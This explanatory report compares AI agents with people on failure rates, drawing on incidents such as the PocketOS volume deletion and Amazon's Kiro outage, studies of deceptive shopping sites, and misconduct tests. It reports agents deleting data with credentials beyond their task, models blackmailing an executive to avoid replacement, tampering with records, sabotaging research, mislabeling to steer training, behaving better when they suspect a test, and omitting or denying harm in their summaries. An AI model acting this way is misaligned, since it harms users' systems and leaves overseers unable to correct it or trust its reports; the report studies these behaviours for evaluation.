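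GitLab's safeguards had already failed without anyone noticing. The daily backup program was the wrong version for the database and stopped with an error each time. The receiving server rejected the emails reporting those errors. Nobody had turned on disk snapshots for the database servers because everyone assumed the other backups worked, and nobody was responsible for testing the backups. GitLab recovered using a copy that existed only because an engineer had made it that afternoon for a different project. Without it, GitLab would have lost nearly 24 hours of data.

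At PocketOS the agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the company's systems, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, writes that it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent had instructions against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. (A model's explanation of its own action is weak evidence of the cause, because the model may simply be producing a plausible account.)

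Crane writes that every token from the hosting company, Railway, has full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but the process of creating a token didn't make the choice clear. They agree that the deletion request took effect at once. A customer who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The offsite copy that saved PocketOS was meant for events such as hardware failures and natural disasters.

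Both deletions happened during attempts to fix something else, and both hit live data by mistake. In each case, the company recovered from a copy made for another purpose. Abdelwahab argues that people understand the difference between live and test systems better than agents do, and that people stop and ask for help when they realise they have made a mistake, while agents tend to keep going. GitLab's engineer did stop and ask for help, but had confused two servers despite knowing the difference between them.

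GitLab's engineer had the authority and a good reason to empty a directory, but did so on the wrong machine. PocketOS's agent made a different kind of error when it chose a deletion that nobody had asked for, using a credential meant for something else. A token that could only manage web addresses would have stopped the agent. GitLab's engineer needed the power to delete, so clearer server labels, which GitLab planned to add, would have helped more. Two cases can't show which kind of error is more common among people or agents, and such cases reach the news for reasons unrelated to how often they happen.

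### Could a person with the same access have done the same?

Amazon attributes its December outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption.

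The critics are mostly Amazon employees who spoke anonymously to the Financial Times. Four people said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire's summary of that report. A senior employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let an agent resolve problems without human intervention. Futurism adds that the engineers had skipped the usual approval by a second person. Amazon replied that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting. It also denied that the earlier incident had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

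A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before staff met to discuss the incidents. According to Amazon, only one of them involved AI tools, and the cause was a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, so it has a commercial reason to blame something other than its AI tools, but the March document is not evidence about what happened in December.

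The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. The decision to delete the environment was the error, while the excessive permissions and missing approval were safeguard failures. If the employees are right, the outage required all three. Amazon's phrase "user error" refers to the safeguard failures but not the decision.

Amazon is right that a person could have caused the outage. One of its own employees caused a much larger one in 2017, when a typing mistake disrupted its storage service for more than four hours and affected products such as Slack and Trello (King, 2017). But Amazon's statement only describes what the permissions allowed, while a human baseline has to show how often people with those permissions would cause such an outage. Suppose 1 in 1,000 engineers would respond to the original fault by deleting the environment, and 1 in 20 runs of the agent would do the same.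 Amazon's statement would still be true, even though the agent would be 50 times as likely to cause the outage.

To test the claim, evaluators could give a group of engineers and many runs of the agent the same fault and the same permissions in a copy of the system, then count the deletions. They could then repeat the test with a second person's approval required. The first test would show how the engineers and the agent differ, and comparing it with the second would show how much of that difference approval removes. Neither Amazon nor its critics have published such figures.

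At PocketOS, a person with the agent's token could have sent the same request. But a person who wanted to delete a volume would more likely have used the website, which gives users 48 hours to undo a deletion. Evaluators therefore need to compare how people and agents normally carry out a task, as well as their permissions.

Both companies changed their safeguards afterwards. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Amazon also runs agents under much tighter conditions. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes one that investigates alarms for the team that runs Kiro. It only reads information in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the on-call engineer decides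 what to do with its diagnosis. A harm rate measured in the December set-up would not apply to this agent, even if both used the same model.

### Teams of agents and teams of people

Most recorded human failures are team failures. At GitLab, several people had a chance to notice that the backups were failing. Companies increasingly run agents in teams too, and a team can behave differently from its members.

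*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, catching 95% of the cases in the test would have cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

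Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. An evaluator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or from the team's results on another task.

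Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Once the researchers accounted for the three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

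This is good evidence that the behaviours are associated with the gap, but weaker evidence that they cause it. The researchers did not assign testing or fixing at random, and a team that tests its program may also be more careful in other ways. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each positive label with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

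The attempts to close the gap are also relevant to the safeguard chain, which assumes that review catches a fixed share of errors. Srinivasan and colleagues tried reviews by dedicated reviewers, fellow programmers and the manager, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems, but none reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who had the authority to change any part of the program. If agents review only their own part of the work, adding reviewers may do little for the safety of the whole.

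The study included no human teams, so it can't show whether agents diffuse responsibility more than people do. People do it too, and Srinivasan and colleagues cite Darley and Latané's 1968 experiments on bystanders in emergencies and Vaughan's 1996 study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The agents' loss of safety in teams could be larger than people's, smaller or about the same.

A human baseline would need both individuals and teams of nine doing the same task, with the same data, tools and conflicting goals. Random assignment would keep the better programmers from ending up mostly on one side. Evaluators could then compare how much safety people lose by working in teams with how much agents lose. They should also let some human teams talk freely, because few programmers work without speaking to their colleagues. Teams would be more realistic if their members had worked together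 before and had a professional duty to patients. Graders should label the human and agent records by the same rules, without knowing how each run ended.

Such a study would be expensive. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each set-up about 30 times per model, and 30 human teams would take 270 people for one set-up. They would provide only 30 independent results, because each team produces one program.

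## Putting people and agents through the same staged situations

The Amazon dispute calls for a staged comparison, in which engineers and an agent face the same fault in a copy of a system. Evaluators stage dangerous situations because severe failures are too rare to measure in ordinary work. In the running example, the agent fails severely once in 10,000 tasks and people half as often. An evaluator who watched each side do 200 ordinary tasks would almost certainly see no severe failures.

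A staged test makes the dangerous situation, or hazard, occur every time. Suppose the hazard arises in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary tasks, and the agent then fails 10% of the time and people 5%. These figures give the same rates as before, because:

severe-failure rate = how often the hazard arises × probability of failure once it arises

With 200 staged runs on each side, evaluators can expect about 20 failures by the agent and 10 by people.

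The test measures only the probability of failure once the hazard arises. Evaluators need records of everyday work to learn how often it arises, which may differ between agents and people. If the agent met the hazard in only 1 of every 4,000 tasks, it would cause 0.25 severe failures per 10,000 tasks, half the human rate, even though it failed twice as often in the test. An agent can also run into hazards that people would not, as PocketOS's agent did when it found a token in an unrelated file.

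### Designing the comparison

Some of the most direct comparisons of people and agents come from online shopping, although medicine has a randomised study of physicians and on-call engineering has its own benchmarks. The shopping comparisons use dark patterns, which are website designs that trick or pressure users into doing something they did not intend, such as a ticked box that adds a paid extra. *SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) put 29 people and five agents through shopping tasks on 55 real websites. Its procedure shows most of the steps in a staged comparison.

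Evaluators first choose a hazard and make sure every participant encounters it. Guo and colleagues wrote a browser extension that inserted one of 123 tricks into a live page that the task required the shopper to visit. A good design also includes the same task without the hazard. Otherwise, evaluators can't tell whether a participant failed because of the hazard or because the task was too hard.

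Both sides then need the same instructions, tools, information and time, which are hard to match. Some agents saw only a picture of the page, while others also received its code. The agents with the code usually closed pop-ups whose close button was hard to see, while people and picture-only agents sometimes missed the button. But two of the agents with the code did much worse with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, possibly because their software marked out the button without the small "Advertisement" label above it. Equal time is also ambiguous, since an agent can do far more than a person in ten minutes. A deadline taken from the real job is easier to defend than an equal number of minutes or clicks.

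Participants must not know what the test is about. Guo and colleagues told people they were in a "simulated online shopping experiment" and asked them to shop naturally. The agents' instructions must also describe the task without warning of tricks.

The same scoring rule, fixed in advance, should apply to people and agents. In *SusBench*, a program recorded whether the shopper clicked a wrong button or left a box ticked, so nobody had to judge intentions. Even an automatic rule can be questionable. One kind of trick hid an extra fee behind a link, and the program counted everyone who never opened the link as having fallen for it. People avoided this trick only 17.6% of the time, and no agent did better.

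Evaluators also need to score whether the participant finished the task, because a participant who can't use the website will avoid most of its tricks. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave one model only the coordinates of the clickable items on each page. The model fell for 6.7% of the tricks but completed none of the tasks.

Finally, the researchers debrief the participants. Guo and colleagues interviewed each person and first asked what they had noticed, because the answers would be worthless once participants knew the study's real purpose. They then revealed that purpose and explained the different kinds of tricks.

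### What happened on the deceptive websites

Guo and colleagues detected no difference between people and agents. People avoided 67.5% of the tricks, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. Both did well against tricks that rely on guilt or false popularity, and badly against confusing wording, preselected options and hidden information.

Cuvin and colleagues found that agents fell for tricks far more often than people did. They recruited 200 people online and did not tell them about the tricks. People fell for 31.0% of the tricks on websites generated for the study and 33.4% on archived copies of real websites. The paper's summary gives the agents' rate as over 70%, but individual agents' rates ranged from 55.0% to 78.5%. When the tricks were removed from the generated tasks, every agent completed at least 98.7% of them, so the tasks themselves were not too hard.

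In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared people working alone with people supervising an agent. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched a recording of OpenAI's agent Operator doing eight others.

| | Guo and colleagues | Cuvin and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29, aged 18 to 37, in a room on campus | 200, recruited and tested online | 22, over video calls |
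| Websites | 55 live sites with inserted tricks | Generated sites and archived real ones | 16 sites built for the study |
| Tricks people fell for | 32.5% | 31.0% generated, 33.4% archived | 0% to 80%, depending on the trick |
| Tricks agents fell for | 31.7% to 37.6% | 59.6% to 78.5% generated, 55.0% to 71.4% archived | One pass or fail per trick, so no rates |

All the agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe the agents of late 2026. They still help explain how two similar experiments can reach opposite conclusions.

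### Why two of the experiments disagree

People fell for almost the same share of tricks in both experiments (31% to 33%), so the disagreement comes from the agents' results, and differences between the participants are unlikely to explain it. Guo and colleagues did test young, well-educated people who shopped online every week, and they cite earlier research in which older and less educated people were easier to trick. If their tricks were also harder, the two effects could have cancelled out.

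Chance doesn't explain the disagreement either. The 29 people in *SusBench* did at least 290 tasks in total. An experiment of that size can easily miss a true difference of five percentage points, but the gap between people and agents in *DECEPTICON* was 22 to 48 points.

Both experiments tested OpenAI's GPT-5, which fell for 31.7% of the tricks in *SusBench* and 70.8% of those on the generated sites in *DECEPTICON*. Because the model was the same, the difference must come partly from something else, possibly the software that connects the model to the browser. *SusBench* ran GPT-5 in a program called Browser Use, while *DECEPTICON* ran it in a simpler one. The only agent that used Browser Use in *DECEPTICON* had the lowest rate there, but it still fell for 59.6% of the tricks on the generated sites, nearly twice the human rate. The software therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

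The content of the tricks may matter more. When the trick was a false claim of popularity, agents in *SusBench* fell for it about 7% of the time. In *DECEPTICON*, agents fell for such tricks 60% to 94% of the time, and people 17.7%. The example in *SusBench* is a free trial unrelated to the shopper's task, so an agent can decline it and carry on. Some tasks in *DECEPTICON* instead ask the agent to choose between products, and the trick promotes one of them. In one such task, a model told to buy the best air fryer closed a pop-up urging it to buy a particular one, but later reasoned that the promotion might be a sign of a worthwhile product and bought it.

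Two other explanations fit the data poorly. Artificial websites can't be the main cause, because the agents also did much worse than people on the archived real ones. The handling of permission requests can't be the main cause either. In *SusBench*, OpenAI's agent often asked for confirmation, and a program answered yes to requests for permission. That removed a safeguard and could only have made the agent look worse, yet this was the experiment where agents did well.

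Researchers would need to test the same agents and similar people on both sets of websites to settle the matter. Until then, the safest reading is that agents of that generation were about as easy to trick as young, experienced shoppers in some situations and much easier to trick in others.

In *DECEPTICON*, dark patterns worked better on agents than on people, even though companies developed them to work on people.

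### People who supervise an agent

Tang and colleagues' figures show that people avoided tricks more often when supervising Operator than when working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often (100%) in four and less often in two. Their paper nevertheless says that people were less likely to fall for tricks as supervisors in 14 tasks. The largest gain was with preselected options, which 33.3% of people avoided alone and 80.0% avoided as supervisors. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so one person changes it by roughly nine percentage points.

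Operator passed 11 of the 16 tests without help and stopped to ask the user to confirm in the other five. People working alone had done badly on the same five tricks, avoiding them between 20% and 45.5% of the time. Supervision helped with most of them, but only a third of supervisors avoided the hidden information and only a quarter avoided an unnecessary registration. Asking the user to confirm is therefore a weak safeguard against tricks that people tend to fall for themselves.

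The supervisors often avoided a trick without noticing it, because they stopped the agent for doing something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. They reported noticing fewer tricks than when they worked alone, and several said they had looked only at the product the agent chose. They were watching a recording, so they could show that they disagreed but could not take over. The experiment therefore measures whether people would have stopped the agent, not how well the two would have finished the job together.

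### An argument over a missing baseline

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents but no people. The agents fell for a single trick 41% of the time on average. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but listed the lack of a human comparison as a concern, and wrote that the problem would be "perhaps less concerning" if people fell for the tricks about as often.

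Ersoy and colleagues agreed that a human baseline would help, but said they could not borrow one from earlier studies of people because those studies used different websites, tricks and tasks. A proper baseline would need participants who matched the census in age, education, employment and internet use, and a deception that did not make them suspicious. They left building one to future work.

They were right not to borrow a baseline from the other two experiments, where the rate for people was 31% to 33%. GPT-5's results show how much a rate can change from one set of websites to another, so those figures may not be a fair comparison for their 41%. However, their standard for participants is stricter than necessary. Thirty office workers would not represent the whole population, but they would show how these tricks work on office workers, which many employers would find useful.

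### Misconduct tests without people

Dark patterns test whether an agent can be misled. Other staged tests check whether it will do something it has reason to know is wrong, and these rarely include people. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, criticise how researchers study "scheming". An AI system schemes when it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

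They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", researchers took it as evidence of language, but nobody had calculated how often she would produce such pairs by chance. The excitement ended after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting him.

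Summerfield and colleagues argue that many studies of scheming also lack a proper comparison. A study may report that a model sometimes departs from perfect behaviour, but any system that produces varied output will do so occasionally. Alarming stories can also make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Suppose researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down. If it wavers, they may report that it resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without worrying anyone. Running both versions would show whether the wavering is related to shutdown.

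Their remedy is a control condition, which shows what causes the behaviour by changing one feature of the situation and leaving everything else the same. A human arm, a group of people who face the same situation, shows whether people do it less than agents do. A study can have either one without the other.

In Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment study, 16 models played an assistant that handles a company's email. The assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, while one model never did with the same prompt. In a control condition, where the assistant faced no replacement and no conflict with the company's goals, none of the models misbehaved. But Anthropic reports no rate for people in the assistant's position.

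The scenario also left few other options. Colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and nobody senior to him was available. Summerfield and colleagues object that such a set-up provides little evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary work.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), again gives case studies and rates only for AI models. In one scenario, a company founder asks an agent to tidy up a record of money he paid himself. The number of runs in which the agent tampered with company records ranged from 0 of 20 for two models to 20 of 20 for another.

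The follow-up does contain a very good control. The researchers asked models to label whether another AI system had obeyed its instructions, and varied only what the label would be used for. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when the correct one would train future models not to refuse such requests, but only 3.3% of the time when the researchers reversed the consequence. The experiment would also be easy to repeat with people, who could read the same transcripts and choose from the same labels.

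### Does misconduct need a human baseline?

One reply to the demand for a human comparison group is that some conduct is unacceptable whatever people would do. An employer who catches an employee blackmailing a manager doesn't ask how many colleagues would have done the same. Lynch and colleagues similarly judge models against written rules, such as OpenAI's requirement that a model refuse to help with illicit behaviour, rather than against what an office worker would do.

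This reply works when the question is whether a developer should fix the behaviour, but it doesn't help an employer choosing between a human assistant and an agent. If half of human assistants would also alter the record when the founder asked, an agent that did so in 8 of 20 runs might leave the company slightly better off, even though it broke the rules.

Another reply is that these tests look for possible failures and do not estimate how common they are. One clear case is enough to prove that a failure can happen, so the proof does not require a human comparison group. Anthropic describes its study as a search for scenarios that elicit harmful behaviour, and says it knows of no such case in real deployments. Lynch and colleagues call their rates a rough guide because they repeatedly adjusted the scenarios against certain models until they found interesting failures.

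Summerfield and colleagues accept that single cases are useful warnings, but argue that researchers must still find out whether the behaviour recurs. In their example, a tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out could have made a mistake, but a pattern of wrong calls suggests cheating.

If researchers tune a scenario until models fail and then put people through it, the results will tend to favor people, because nobody has tuned the scenario to make people fail. A fair comparison needs scenarios chosen before either people or models have tried them, or an equally determined search for scenarios in which people misbehave.

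### Participants who suspect a test

Staged tests are only useful if participants behave roughly as they would at work. People in a laboratory may be more careful because they know someone is watching, or less careful because they have nothing to lose. Guo and colleagues gave each participant a $15 gift card, and Tang and colleagues supplied fictional personal details. Nobody who missed a hidden fee had to pay it. Guo and colleagues say they don't know how closely their participants' behaviour matched their real shopping. Researchers could raise the stakes by giving people a budget and letting them keep whatever they don't spend.

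Blackmail is much harder to stage. People playing an employee who is about to lose their job might send the threat because they know it will hurt nobody, or hold back because a researcher will read it. The measured rate could be far above or below the true rate.

Researchers also need ethical approval to deceive people. Guo and colleagues obtained it from their universities, as did Tang and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also checked that none of their tricks used extreme shaming language, and asked participants before the sessions for permission to publish anonymised recordings. An ethics committee may accept a misleading checkbox but refuse a scenario that makes someone believe they are about to lose their job. A realistic human baseline is therefore often hardest to get for the most severe failures.

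Both people and AI agents sometimes show signs of suspecting that a situation is staged. Four of the 29 people in *SusBench* suspected that the researchers had planted some of the tricks. One had noticed that the tricks looked alike on different websites, which researchers can avoid by varying the design. In a scenario about sabotaging an AI company's research, Lynch and colleagues found that the possibility of a test came up in 12 of 20 runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5 of 20 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and at most 2 of 20 with any model from outside Google.

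A model that suspects it is being tested can look safer than it is. When Anthropic asked Claude to decide whether its situation was real, Claude misbehaved less in the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. In later work that Lynch and colleagues cite, researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. The effect isn't universal, since Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the research in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and 4 of the 8 where it did not.

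These suspicion rates aren't comparable between people and models. Guo and colleagues asked people directly, while Lynch and colleagues counted only the suspicions that models happened to write down, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Evaluators could ask people and models the same question after the test, and report failures separately for participants who suspected something and those who did not. For a model that voices suspicion in 60% of runs, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, they would need about 500 runs to collect 200 with no voiced suspicion.

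## How incident records distort the comparison

Staged tests show how often people and agents fail once a hazard arises. To learn how often they fail in ordinary work, evaluators have to use records such as incident reports, news stories and company logs, none of which contains every failure. A failure's reporting probability is the chance that it appears in the record. If that probability is higher for agents than for people, agents will look worse than they are.

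### How a failure enters a record

A failure appears in public incident data only if someone notices it, attributes it to a person or an agent, reports it, makes the report public and sorts it into a category.

An agent's failures are usually easier to reconstruct than a person's, because its commands are logged. But someone has to suspect a problem and read the log, and the agent's own summary may give them no reason to suspect one. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents and ran current models through them. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 runs, and its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of them. GPT-5.6-luna did the same in 18 of the 49 runs in which it caused harm.

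People can often correct a mistake before anyone else reacts. NASA's *Altitude Deviations* (2008), a set of reports from aviation staff, includes a pilot who was supposed to stay at 1,500 feet after take-off, climbed to 1,920 feet to avoid a flock of birds and came back down. Air traffic control made no comment. If the pilot had not reported the event, there would probably be no record of it.

Failures can be wrongly attributed to either agents or people. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. In the Amazon outage, employees blamed the agent, while the company blamed the agent's users.

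People who make mistakes have reasons to keep quiet about them, including the risk of discipline and lawsuits. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* warns that staff may not be fully open about their own or their colleagues' errors, and that organisations may be tempted to suppress embarrassing information. An agent has no job to protect, and a customer whose data it destroyed may be eager to publicise the loss, as PocketOS's founder was. But a company that damages its own systems with an agent has the same reasons to keep quiet as any other employer.

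Journalists probably find a database deleted by an agent more newsworthy than one deleted by an engineer, at least while agents are new. The catalogues that collect such stories accept only events that involve AI, so they exclude an engineer's identical mistake. Anyone comparing agents with people needs a separate record of human failures, which will have its own rules about what to include.

### Equal failure rates, unequal records

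The effect of these differences on a comparison is:

observed rate ratio = true rate ratio × (agent reporting probability ÷ human reporting probability)

Suppose agents and people each fail 100 times in 10,000 tasks. If the incident record includes 60% of the agents' failures and 20% of the people's, it will contain 60 agent failures and 20 human ones. Agents will then appear to fail three times as often as people, even though the true rates are equal.

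The same reporting probabilities can also reverse a result. In the running example, the agent fails 20 times in 10,000 tasks and people fail 50 times, but the record would contain 12 of the agent's failures and 10 of the people's. The agent would appear to fail 1.2 times as often as people, when it fails 0.4 times as often.

Modest differences at each step can produce a threefold gap in reporting. A failure has to pass all five steps to reach the record, so the chances multiply. If an agent's failure is 25% more likely than a person's to pass each step, it is about three times as likely to be recorded (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05).

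The formula doesn't account for false reports, duplicate entries or failures wrongly attributed to agents or people. It also requires the exposure for both agents and people. Most agent catalogues don't measure exposure, so analysts can't use them to calculate even the observed rate ratio.

### When minor failures go unrecorded

Minor failures are usually less likely to be recorded than severe ones. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists an incident's perceived severity among the factors that can influence whether aviation staff report it. Recorded failures therefore tend to look more severe than failures in general.

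Incident records can make either agents or people look better than they are. In 100,000 tasks, the agent in the running example has 190 minor failures and 10 severe ones, while people have 495 minor and 5 severe. Suppose every severe failure is recorded, but the share of minor failures that gets recorded varies.

| Minor failures in the record | Severe share, agent | Severe share, people |
|---|---|---|
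| All of them | 5% | 1% |
| Half of the agent's, a tenth of the people's | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| 2% of the agent's, half of the people's | 72% | 2% |

In the second row, the agent's failures look no more severe than the people's, although they are really five times as likely to be severe. This could happen if software logs the agent's small errors while employees don't report theirs. In the third row, the agent's failures look more than 30 times as likely to be severe. An analyst could get this result by taking agent failures from the news and human failures from an employer's incident register.

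### Three catalogues of agent failures

Researchers published three large collections of agent incidents in 2026. Kumar, HN and colleagues searched security advisories, incident databases, company disclosures, court records and the press for *The Agent Incident Registry*. Wang, Alam and colleagues built theirs for ROGUE-AI, a replication project. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* uses the third collection, which includes the faulty login check from Lovable.

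| | Agent Incident Registry | ROGUE-AI | *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 487 records | 199 incidents | 695 incidents |
| Period | 2022 to September 2026 | January 2025 to October 2026 | 2016 to June 2026 |
| Sources | 17 kinds of source | Web searches by AI agents | Two public incident databases |
| Demonstrations by researchers | Included | Included | Excluded |

Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidates for the registry and merged the duplicates. They required each record to have a source they could open and a quotation showing that the event happened. In 336 records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm to someone.

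The 24% share of records with real harm depends on the mix of two kinds of record, so it doesn't measure how often agent failures cause harm. In the full registry, 285 records are vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed or attacks they demonstrated, and only 5 of these involved real harm. Another 92 are failures without an attacker, and 87 of them did harm, presumably because near misses of this kind seldom become public. Excluding one security researcher's website, which supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with real harm, raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

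The mix of real events and demonstrations can also create patterns that have nothing to do with agents. Among the 336 records, the share with real harm rises from 8% for AI assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. This is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because the records of autonomous systems include far more real events and far fewer demonstrations. When Kumar and colleagues gave every level of autonomy in the full registry the same mix, the share was 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems, though some of the adjusted figures rest on very few records. They write that their counts don't estimate how common failures are, how risky a company's products are or how well safeguards work. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

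ROGUE-AI began with 253 reported incidents and used AI agents to compare each report with the most detailed source they could find. The agents corrected 76 reports, found 2 that the sources contradicted and could not confirm 7. The final 199 incidents are verified cases in which an action chosen by the AI agent involved caused the harm or achieved an attacker's goal. In 2025, 13 of these incidents had no attacker and 50 had one. From January to October 2026, 77 had no attacker and 59 had one.

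Recorded incidents without an attacker rose about sevenfold per month. This could mean that agents became more dangerous, that they did seven times as much work, or that their work increased by less while press attention also grew. Wang, Alam and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue probably over-represents incidents that people write about.

The two catalogues also differ in how often real harm involved an attacker. In ROGUE-AI, 62 of the 72 incidents (86%) that caused harm outside tests had no attacker. In the registry, 34 of the 81 harmful cases (42%) in which a generative system acted had no attacker. Each figure can be accurate for its own catalogue, because the registry draws heavily on security sources, which focus on attacks, while ROGUE-AI puts attack campaigns known only from threat reports in a separate group.

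ROGUE-AI's replications test whether the reported cause produces the harm, which a catalogue can't do. Five models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs when the hazard was present and in at most 1% when it was absent. No people took part in the replications.

Some replications failed because public reports contain too little detail. One version of the Amazon outage never reproduced. Wang, Alam and colleagues explain that reports of such cases describe the harmful command but little of what led to it. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases usually lack sensitive evidence such as an agent's written reasoning. They recommend that developers keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request.

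The third collection uses the broadest definition of an agent. In 453 of its 695 incidents, the user was involved at each step, and many of these concern chatbots that invented sources or encouraged emotional dependence. Such chatbot incidents would not count under a definition that requires an agent to act through tools. According to the paper, the collection may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and failures caught inside organisations rarely appear in it. The collection has a category for errors that went undetected, but somebody eventually detected the errors in all 152 of its incidents.

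### Fifty years of voluntary reports in aviation

Records of human failure have the same problem. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff use to report incidents in confidence. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up the original programme and promised leniency to people who reported, but *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* recounts that many in aviation distrusted an agency that could also punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can avoid a penalty by reporting it within 10 days, unless the case involves an accident, a crime or a recent earlier violation.

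According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. This doesn't mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous, because the number of reports also depends on the amount of flying. *Part 135 and Business Operator Low Altitude Events* (Koteskey and Hooey, 2024) shows that the number of reports fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic reduced air traffic.

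NASA warns users not to treat the reports as a random sample. It receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft leaving their assigned altitude, and says these could be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. A problem may also seem concentrated in one area because the pilots there are more willing to report it. In the 2008 set, 21 of the 50 reports concern departures from Teterboro airport in New Jersey. We can't tell from the reports alone whether the departure procedure was unusually confusing or the pilots who used it were unusually willing to report.

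The one statistical conclusion NASA considers safe is that the number of reports is a minimum count of events. If 881 people report separate events of one kind, at least 881 such events happened. This assumes that the reports are true, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says the agency does not verify them.

The database also leaves out the most severe events. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, accident reports go to a separate investigation board, and fewer than 20% of the other submitted reports enter the database. If an analyst compared the database with the registry's failures that involved no attacker, 95% of which caused harm, the agents' failures would look far more severe than the pilots'. The two collections' inclusion rules would produce that result whether or not the agents' failures were actually more severe.

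NASA and the FAA both recommend using the reports to find hazards and learn how events unfold. Agent catalogues are useful in the same way, and they can help people design staged tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test relies on an attacker's hidden instructions, so none would show whether an agent deletes data when there is no attacker.

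### Correcting for missing reports

The simplest remedy is to compare only failures above a severity floor, a level of harm beyond which nearly every failure is recorded, whether an agent or a person caused it. Drivers, for example, leave many minor crashes unreported but few fatal ones. If 95% of agents' failures and 90% of people's failures above the floor are recorded, the observed ratio of agents' failure rate to people's will be only about 6% too high. However, few failures remain to compare, and a floor doesn't ensure that the record correctly shows who caused them. A long outage may be widely known, for instance, while the company blames "a configuration problem" and never says whether a person or an agent caused it.

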